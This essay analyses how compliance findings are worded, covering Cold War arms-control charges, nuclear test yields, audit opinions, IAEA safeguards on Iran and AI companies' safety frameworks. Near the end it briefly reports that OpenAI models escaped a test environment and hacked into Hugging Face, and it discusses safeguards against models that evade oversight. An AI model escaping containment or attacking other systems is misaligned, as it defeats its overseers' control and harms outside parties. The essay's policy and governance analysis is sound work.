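The sentence in the 1984 fact sheet that asserted the biological programme also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in toxin attacks in Asia. Refugees had described a "yellow rain", which the US government said contained poisons made by fungi. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In March 1987 Reagan reported that several analytical efforts to investigate continuing reports of attacks had had "no positive results", and that there was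 "therefore" no basis for changing the finding. That inference is odd, because failing to find toxins in later samples counts slightly against the earlier alleged attacks, even though it does not refute them, and so gives no reason to stay just as confident. Scientists still dispute the charge. The fact sheet gave both claims a single grade, but the Russians later confirmed the biological programme, while nobody has confirmed the toxin attacks.

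The SALT II finding on the SS-16 was weak from the start. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that in March 1983 the Defense Department had told a senator in writing that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational at Plesetsk. Ten months later the administration called their deployment a probable violation. The encryption finding was weak for a different reason. Everyone agreed that Moscow was encoding its data, but the treaty banned this only when it "impedes verification", a phrase nobody had defined. The Federation still thought the American claim was probably justified. After Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, the annual reports stopped examining these issues and never confirmed or withdrew the "probable" SS-16 finding.

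Little about the exercise was open to dispute except how much notice Moscow had given. The 1985 directive states that Moscow gave none of the required information, but by 1987 the charge was that it had not given all of it.

### The dispute over nuclear test yields

The "likely violation" deserves a closer look because outsiders could check much of the reasoning. A seismic station far from a nuclear test records its P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists turn the size of these waves into a magnitude, written $m_b$, and then use tests of known yield to turn the magnitude into kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by a research agency of the US Congress, gives the general form:

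$$m_b = A + B\log_{10} Y + \text{bias}$$

Here $Y$ is the yield in kilotons, $A$ and $B$ are constants fitted to past tests, and the bias is a correction for the difference between one test site and another. Solving for the yield gives

$$Y = 10^{(m_b - A - \text{bias})/B}$$

The bias matters because the US formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a P wave. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets the wave through, so the same bomb produces a bigger signal there than in Nevada. American seismologists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

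The government's own values of $A$ and $B$ were classified, but seismologists have published others. For Nevada, Murphy's values of 1981 are $A = 3.92$ and $B = 0.81$, for explosions in well-sealed holes below the water table. For Semipalatinsk, Ringdal and colleagues arrived in 1992 at $A = 4.45$ and $B = 0.75$, which need no bias term because they describe that site directly. Suppose that a Soviet test registers a magnitude of exactly 6.0:

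| Formula | Working | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, no correction | $10^{(6.0-3.92)/0.81}$ | 370 kt |
| Nevada, bias of 0.2 | $10^{(6.0-3.92-0.2)/0.81}$ | 209 kt |
| Nevada, bias of 0.35 | $10^{(6.0-3.92-0.35)/0.81}$ | 137 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | $10^{(6.0-4.45)/0.75}$ | 117 kt |

The same recording can indicate a test at more than twice the limit or one well below it, depending on the assumed bias. With the Nevada formula, the estimate crosses the limit at a bias of about 0.32.

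The government chose a value on the wrong side of that line, or close to it. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the Air Force office in charge of monitoring began reporting yields well over the limit as soon as the treaty took effect in 1976. The next year its scientific review panel unanimously agreed that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be relatively sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Geophysical evidence put the full difference between the sites at about 0.3 to 0.4, so half is roughly the 0.2 in the table.

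Wanting to miss no violation is reasonable in a military monitoring office. But the panel put its caution into the estimate itself, and officials then read the estimate as if it were the best guess. It would have been better to use the most likely value for the yield, and to be cautious afterwards, when deciding how much suspicion justified a protest. (The auditor in the invented Californian case would make the same mistake by raising the 24% to 50% because a late report would be serious.)

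Random error also caused confusion. Analysts quoted an uncertainty of a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tests right at the limit, about half of its tests will appear to exceed it, and nearly a quarter will measure above 190 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But van der Vink and Paine put the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less at under 1 in 40, and a government planning to cheat could not know in advance whether a test would measure too high or too low.

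The administration had some evidence. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists described a study by the Defense Department's research agency that counted nine Soviet tests above 150 kilotons since 1976, one of them just over 300. The largest signals from Kazakhstan also grew markedly about two years after the treaty took effect, around the time the United States revised its formula. Some critics suspected that Moscow had learned of the change and raised its yields to match. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden had a more innocent explanation, that the Soviet Union was moving its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan and raising the yield in steps to see how badly the explosions shook a nearby city.

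The Office of Technology Assessment reported in May 1988 that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. About the same number of American tests came out above the limit when it applied the same method to them. All the estimates lay within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons, and the office cited statistical studies concluding that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) had been blunter, referring to "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating".

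These critics were not all independent of one another. Gregory van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment study before he co-wrote the 1993 article, and his co-author worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group whose scientists had set up monitoring stations near the Soviet site. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, reached the same conclusion, and its verification chief reported it to a Senate committee in 1987. Administration witnesses called the congressional study "flawed" but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

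The administration distrusted seismology and wanted to replace it with CORRTEX, a method in which engineers bury a cable about ten metres from the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes it. In 1988 the two countries tried both methods on one explosion at each other's sites. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured the American bomb's yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, estimated 140 kilotons. The State Department announced that the test was "in conformity" with the treaty, which it probably was, but in doing so it made an allowance for measurement error that it had long denied to Soviet tests.

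For the Soviet test on 14 September, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave and obtained 113 kilotons from formulas they had derived before the experiment. The joint experiments showed that seismologists had been essentially right about the difference between the two sites. That also bears on the older tests, because the rock under Kazakhstan had not changed. Later work is consistent with this, as the formula in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) closely matches the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s, though those are Moscow's own figures. The Soviet Union also gave Washington the yields of five earlier tests and agreed to their publication, but the US government refused to release them.

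The Reagan administration kept the finding after most of the case for it had failed. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that it "stands" while the government reviewed its methods, and in December he put off an update until the spring. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency repeated the finding "after careful and thorough deliberation". Asked for the reasoning, he answered that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely" the Soviets were violating the treaty. So by then "likely" meant that the government's instruments could not rule out a violation, and it gave no indication of how probable one was.

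The finding that the Soviet Union had likely violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was probably wrong. A few Soviet tests may have gone slightly over the limit of 150 kilotons, but the treaty allowed for one or two small accidental breaches a year. Nobody formally withdrew the charge, but in February 1990 the first Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation". It wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the threshold, which left room for the evidence to have been misread. That September the Senate unanimously approved ratification of the 1974 treaty, with new verification rules.

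### Were the findings calibrated?

A government is well calibrated if its findings prove true about as often as it says they will. About twenty of every hundred findings it calls 80% likely should prove wrong, so one wrong finding doesn't show bad calibration. The failure of the test-yield charge therefore doesn't by itself show that "likely" was unjustified, but the way the government arrived at the word does.

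Seven findings are far too few to settle the question. Four of them were hedged in 1984. Moscow confirmed the one on the radar, the one on test yields was probably wrong, and this report treats those on the SS-25 and the SS-16 as unresolved. The success rate could be anywhere from one in four to three in four, and nobody said what "probable" meant, so there is no stated number to compare it with. Even if all seven findings were settled and each had been given a stated probability of 80%, they would prove little. A perfectly calibrated author would get at least four right about 97% of the time, but an author who was right only half the time would still get at least four right in half of all cases.

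Counting the yearly repetitions as separate findings would not help, because the government repeated the test-yield charge with much the same correction, and any error would recur each time. The administration also chose the seven issues because it suspected a breach, so there is no record of how often it was right when it saw no problem.

Firm wording did not guarantee that a finding was correct. The radar charge, which the administration hedged in 1984, is the clearest success, while the toxin charge, which it stated flatly, is still in dispute. The firm finding on the biological programme held up, and the hedge on the test yields was justified and, if anything, too weak. The administration was more careful where it could see gaps in its evidence, as with the missiles and the tests. It did not take that care with the toxins, where the main risk was that its samples did not contain what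 it thought they did.

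## Should a broken promise be reported differently from a broken law?

A 1984 Reagan administration fact sheet, held by the Reagan Library, called Soviet encryption of missile-test data a violation of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment after that. The rule's status changed in 1981 because the US government made clear that it would not ratify SALT II, which it had signed in 1979. The administration did not suggest that the Soviet practice had also changed that year.

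Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, unless it has made clear that it will not join. The administration held that this duty ended for both sides when the United States announced that it would not ratify SALT II, which left only two parallel promises. The United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did likewise, and the Soviet Union had said that it would abide by the terms too. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was also unratified, but neither side had indicated that it would not ratify it, so the administration treated a Soviet test above the limit as a breach of law.

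The argument is weakest for the period before 1981. A state that has only signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, but it can break a single clause without doing so. Hiding test data arguably does defeat the purpose of a treaty that depends on each side being able to check the other, but the administration did not say so in the fact sheet. The finding of a broken promise may therefore have been the safer of the two, because Moscow had promised to abide by the provisions themselves, not just to preserve the treaty's purpose.

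The fact sheet had a useful line on the agreement's legal status above the findings, and then used the same word, "violation", for laws and promises alike. The covering letter was less careful. Reagan mentioned "legal obligations and political commitments" at the start but then listed the Biological Weapons Convention and the Helsinki Final Act in one sentence as agreements that the Soviet Union "is violating", although only the first is legally binding.

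### One word or two

The State Department now uses "violation" only for breaches of law and calls a broken promise "non-adherence". By that usage, the Soviet Union violated its obligations on encryption until 1981 and did not adhere to its commitments afterwards.

One argument for reporting them differently is that the remedies differ. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties may be entitled to suspend some of their own duties or to take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. A broken political promise gives them no new legal rights, but they hardly need any, since they can lawfully drop their own promises at any time. Calling a broken political promise a "violation" may therefore lead readers to expect legal consequences that do not exist.

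The other argument is that loose wording turns promises into law after the fact. Governments often choose a non-binding text because they can agree on it faster or because they are willing to promise more when no court can hold them to it. If other governments then describe every lapse in legal terms, cautious states will promise less next time.

The case against using different words is that a broken promise may do the same harm as a broken law. American analysts found encrypted data no easier to read in 1982 than in 1980. To most people "did not adhere" sounds like a lapse in paperwork, and the department does use it for such lapses, as with Uzbekistan's missing data on its armed forces. But it would have to use the same words for a secret nuclear test that broke a moratorium. The verb suggests severity but conveys only legal status.

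The split also forces the auditor to settle a commitment's legal status before choosing a word, and sometimes that status is in doubt. For example, it is disputed whether signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty are already legally bound not to test. Neither "violation" nor "non-adherence" can express a finding that a state broke a commitment that may or may not have been legally binding.

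On balance, the 1984 wording, "violation of a political commitment", seems better than the modern one. It states the commitment's status separately from the breach, and it doesn't make the breach sound milder than it should. However, the qualifier is easy to drop, as Reagan's letter shows.

### Separate opinions on one scale

European regulators, by contrast, use the same scale for legal obligations and voluntary commitments but require a separate overall opinion on each. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, an official summary of the audit rules, the auditor must give one overall opinion on compliance with the Act's obligations and another on compliance with any voluntary commitments the platform has made under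 codes of conduct. The auditor also gives a conclusion on each audited obligation or commitment. The grades for both kinds of requirement are "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

The auditor gives one opinion on the law and a separate one on each code the platform has signed. "Negative" means that the platform fell short, and the heading shows whether it broke the law or a promise. The consequences still differ, since the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, whereas signing a code is voluntary.

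Two codes have come into the audits so far, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The code on illegal hate speech dates from 2016 and became part of the DSA framework in 2025. The code on disinformation dates from 2018 and enters the audits with the 2025–2026 cycle. Of the seven platforms that had signed the hate speech code, five included it in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments.

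A separate opinion makes such gaps visible. If the auditor had folded the code into a general opinion on the Act, few readers would have noticed that TikTok's results were missing. But an auditor can only give a separate opinion on commitments a platform has signed. A company that promises nothing gets no negative opinion, so the absence of one is little evidence of how it behaves.

### AI companies' promises

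In 2023 the White House negotiated eight voluntary commitments with leading AI companies, including commitments to test models before release and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the companies with a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 52%. For model weight security, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

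A zero for security means only that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company may still have guarded its weights, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. The 52% is a share of the available points, not the probability that a typical company kept its word, and it does not show how much the missing points matter. An auditor with access to the companies might raise some of these scores a great deal and lower others.

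At the Seoul summit in May 2024, major developers promised to publish safety frameworks and keep to them. The evidence on those promises is mostly individual cases. Gallagher collects several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. Elon Musk's company xAI published a fairly complete framework in August 2025, six months after its deadline. The company ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

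Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had run further checks. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

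The doubt in the xAI case is about what the promise covered. In the Google case, it is about which model users were talking to, and Google could settle that with a few records. A percentage score would record both doubts as lost points. Gallagher also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of their compliance were still limited.

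### How a promise becomes law

California's SB 53 made large developers' frameworks legally binding when it took effect in January 2026. It also bars these companies from making misleading statements about their compliance, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the Act requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Within those topics, each company largely sets its own rules. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty to publish a framework and follow it.

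Large developers' frameworks went from promise to law on 1 January 2026, the reverse of the change to SALT II's encryption rule in 1981. If a developer broke its framework in the same way in December 2025 and January 2026, the first breach was non-adherence and the second was a violation of state law. An auditor whose period covers both months needs two findings, or one that gives the date the framework's legal status changed.

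Because the law makes a company's own words binding, it gives the company a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, while its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached, and expects that an audit against it would probably find Anthropic compliant. Gallagher writes as a critic, but opponents of turning promises into law would predict the two-document arrangement itself.

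Strict rules also have problems. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that its strict if-then rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it. Dean Ball, a policy writer, defends SB 53's light touch, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards.

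The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with a binding law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. A provider that follows the code can use it to demonstrate that it meets those duties, and one that does not sign must demonstrate this by other adequate means. Gallagher writes that the code imposes obligations on its signatories, which is close enough in practice but would be wrong in an audit finding. A signatory that ignores one of the code's measures has not necessarily broken the Act, though it has lost its easiest way of showing that it complied. An auditor should report the lapse from the code first, and then say separately whether anything else shows that the company met its legal duty.

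### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. Within days the Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

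Much of the case is undisputed. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the model was its first release treated as High in that category. It applied this treatment as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

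The two sides disagree about whether the framework required anything more. The relevant text is in the High cybersecurity row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For large-scale internal deployment, the safeguards column lists protection "meeting High standard against misalignment," meaning protection against a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, with no further condition. But the risk column describes a model that bypasses OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

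The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, so High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the requirement. OpenAI reads the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards column too. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when both capabilities occur together.

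OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI says it picks safeguards by identifying plausible ways the risk could arise in a particular deployment. If the risk needs an autonomous model, a model without autonomy may need no safeguard against it. A row in a second table requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. That row would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity were enough by itself, although it would still add something for biology.

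The Midas Project's reading seems stronger, though. The condition is missing from the one place where a reader would look for it. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show a model is safe against misalignment. That makes low autonomy something to demonstrate under the safeguards requirement, not a reason to be exempt from it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review written before the dispute, when nobody had a stake in the answer, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard. That was a passing remark, however, and may not have taken autonomy into account. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote after the release that the documents did not look ambiguous.

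OpenAI's account of what it meant is weak evidence, since the company published it only when the model was ready to ship and stood to gain from it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project here. But they also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would favour OpenAI. A framework that is half company policy and half legal duty fits neither rule neatly.

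There is also a factual dispute about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no evidence of this, but also that it had no robust way to test for it and relied on proxies. The other evidence is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought some of the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led a benchmark of autonomous work.

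Assuming that the framework was legally binding and that OpenAI used the model widely inside the company, the possibilities are:

| What triggers the safeguards | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had it |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity alone | Probably a breach, unless OpenAI showed the lack of autonomy well enough | Breach |
| High cybersecurity with long-range autonomy | No breach | Breach |

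If the model had long-range autonomy, OpenAI was in breach on either reading of the wording. An investigator might therefore start by examining the model, although most of the public argument was about the text. The investigator would also need to know when large-scale internal use began, because the safeguards requirement applies to internal deployment, not public release. SB 53 does not cover any use before January 2026.

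On the public evidence, an auditor using the State Department's grades would report a fairly strong compliance concern, not a violation. Better tests of the model and a ruling on a single sentence could remove most of the doubt.

### A second framework, and a lawsuit

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the document SB 53 requires. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and to assigning each risk a tier from one to three. By mid-September OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving any tiers in their system cards. The Midas Project alleged at least three breaches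 of the law during the year.

The September allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, since anyone can read the system cards and see that the tiers are missing. It is still unclear whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately and, if so, whether the framework required it to publish them. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and described the new document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation.

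That answer leaves the status of the older framework unclear. If only the new document counts under SB 53, the sentence at issue in February may have become only a promise again in May, much as the SALT II rules did in 1981. An auditor of OpenAI would have to state which document each finding rests on, and the company could help by saying which document applies.

A promise can also have legal consequences without a statute like SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a suit based on public nuisance and the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)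 reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

If that argument succeeds, a company that breaks a voluntary promise while publicly claiming to keep it may be breaking the law. A finding of non-adherence would then be evidence in a legal case, provided the auditor recorded the exact promise, the date the company broke it and what the company was telling the public at the time.

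## What should an inspector say when it could not see enough?

OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex would mislead anyone who did not know that the company had no robust test for it. Accountants and nuclear inspectors have dealt with incomplete evidence for decades and have fixed wording for it. Accountants choose the wording according to how much of a company's accounts the missing evidence could affect. Nuclear inspectors base the wording of their yearly conclusion about a country on how much of the country they have a right to see.

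### When an accountant cannot approve the accounts

An auditor gives an "unmodified" opinion when satisfied with a company's accounts, or when any problem is too small to be material. If a problem is material, the opinion under International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) depends on whether the auditor found a misstatement or could not get enough evidence to tell, and on whether the effect is pervasive.

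| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion: the accounts are right "except for the effects of" the problem | Adverse opinion: the accounts as a whole are wrong |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are right "except for the possible effects of" the problem | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

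IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, from South Africa's audit regulator, defines an effect as pervasive if it spreads beyond specific items in the accounts, is confined to an item that makes up a substantial proportion of them, or is a flaw in a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts. Ireland's regulator, IAASA, kept this definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). The professional body CPA Ireland gives half of an account balance as an example, but this is a loose guide because half of a small account may be a tiny part of the accounts as a whole. CPA Ireland adds that the decision is entirely a matter for the auditor's judgement.

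A hypothetical company has assets of $200 million and a yearly profit of $20 million. Its auditor treats errors above $1 million as material, following a common rule of thumb of 5% of profit. An unrecorded bill for $400,000 is below that threshold, so it does not change the auditor's opinion.

Now suppose a customer who owes the company $3 million has gone bankrupt, and the managers refuse to write off the debt. The true profit is $17 million, not $20 million. The error is three times the threshold but affects a single debt, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion. Suppose instead that the company values its stock at $90 million and the auditor establishes that it is worth $40 million. The $20 million profit becomes a $30 million loss and total assets fall by a quarter, so the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

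The same company might keep $3 million of stock in a warehouse that a flood has cut off. The auditor can't count the stock, and at worst all of it is gone. The auditor again gives a qualified opinion, but adds the word "possible". If a cyberattack has wiped the sales and stock records, so that nobody can check $120 million of assets or any of the year's revenue, the auditor disclaims an opinion.

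The auditor bases this choice on how large the misstatement in the warehouse could be, regardless of how likely it is, so a warehouse that is almost certainly full gets the same opinion as one that looks suspicious. "Qualified" also covers both a proven error and a gap in the evidence. An investor who hears only that the accounts were qualified has to look up the auditor's reasons to find out which.

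A company with something to hide might prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion, but ISA 705 makes it harder to hide problems this way. If managers block the auditor's work and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign if that is practicable and lawful, and may disclaim only if it is not. An auditor who disclaims must also describe any other material misstatement they know of, so wiping the sales records would not keep the bankrupt customer out of the report. Some auditors of large online platforms have also begun to issue disclaimers.

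### How hard the auditor looked

A clean opinion also needs some indication of the work behind it. *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* covers work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, such as checking whether a company obeyed a law. It is the current version of the standard, issued by the IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards.

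The standard allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, saying that in our opinion the company "complies", in all material respects, with the law. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" that causes us to believe the company does not comply. An earlier edition, in Masomo Msingi's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, explicitly tied the positive form to reasonable assurance.

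The negative form can be true after very little work. Suppose a company should have filed thousands of forms and 5% of them are missing. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 60% chance of finding none missing, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. For an auditor who checks sixty, the chance is below 5%. If neither finds a missing form, both could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a summary of the work performed, without which a reader learns almost nothing from the sentence.

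The level of assurance is easy to miss. The model opinions in ISAE 3000 do not contain the word "assurance", according to a document on greenhouse-gas standards from XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter for accounting and auditing. Readers have to know that the opinion's grammar indicates the level.

### From "declared" to "all" nuclear material

The IAEA's annual Safeguards Statement gives its conclusions about each group of states. Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. Inspectors can then say whether any declared material is missing and whether the declared plants have made anything they should not have. They learn much less about undeclared plants.

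Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from inspectors before 1991. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA access to more information and locations. If inspectors also find no sign of undeclared material or activities in the country as a whole, the IAEA's conclusion covers "all nuclear material" instead of only "declared nuclear material".

Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news outlet, summarizes the 2025 figures in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, and a European Union statement confirms the 75 and the 63.

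| What the IAEA can inspect | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| The same agreements, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
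| Comprehensive agreement, with most inspections suspended in an old small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | Declared material, but only at sites that escaped attack |
| Particular items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items stayed in peaceful activities |
| Selected facilities in the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT | 5 | Material there stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

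These groups add up to the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards. Three more NPT members had no comprehensive agreement in force, so the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about them.

The scale grades access, not suspicion. The 11 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material. The IAEA explains that it has too little information to draw a conclusion about them because the old protocol suspends their duty to send an initial report on their material. Grenada and Zambia were among four states that amended their protocols in 2025. Their nuclear activities presumably did not change, but the IAEA can now draw a conclusion about them. Reading the table as a ranking of the states most likely to build nuclear weapons would wrongly put Grenada's former group near the top.

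### Iran before the attacks

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. Iran applied the Additional Protocol for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, three sites that Iran had never declared. A fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, had been cleared before they could examine it, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

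Particles prove that uranium was present, but not who brought it or why. Iran suggested sabotage in a formal reply, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA said that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for Lavisan-Shian, Varamin or Turquzabad.

The uranium accounts did not add up either. Inspectors check nuclear material much as a bank checks its cash:

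$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

In an invented example, a laboratory starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, so it should hold 90 kg. If the inspectors weigh only 85 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for. Scales accurate to 1 kg can't explain that gap, but careless records or a secret experiment could. The real discrepancy concerned uranium once held at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran.

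In May 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi sent the Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee the IAEA, the full assessment it had requested, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the IAEA now linked the missing uranium to the four sites. The inspectors concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ended in the early 2000s. They also concluded that Iran had kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad until 2018, but they did not know where it was now. According to Iran International, they had "no assessment regarding the source" of some of the particles. Stating this alongside the firm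 conclusions was useful because it showed readers where the inference stopped.

The IAEA had earlier closed its file on Marivan after receiving a "possible explanation", and considered the matter "no longer outstanding at this stage", according to World Israel News' *IAEA closes two probes into Iran nuclear program*. Iran objects that the IAEA later changed its conclusions on issues it had settled, according to Mehr News Agency's *ايران*. The original wording left room for this, since it called the explanation only "possible" and the matter closed only "at this stage". But the IAEA would have been in a stronger position if it had stated at the time what would reopen the file.

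### What the inspectors said and what the Board decided

On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that, until Iran helped to resolve these issues, the IAEA would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. He was describing what the inspectors could establish, not accusing Iran of diverting anything.

Three days later the Board adopted a resolution with two separate findings, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes. It found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared material constitute "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. In an accountant's terms, Iran got an adverse opinion on cooperation and a disclaimer on diversion. The first finding needed much less evidence, because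 the IAEA's own files show which of its questions Iran had answered. Headlines that reduce both findings to "non-compliance" make it sound as if inspectors had caught Iran building a bomb.

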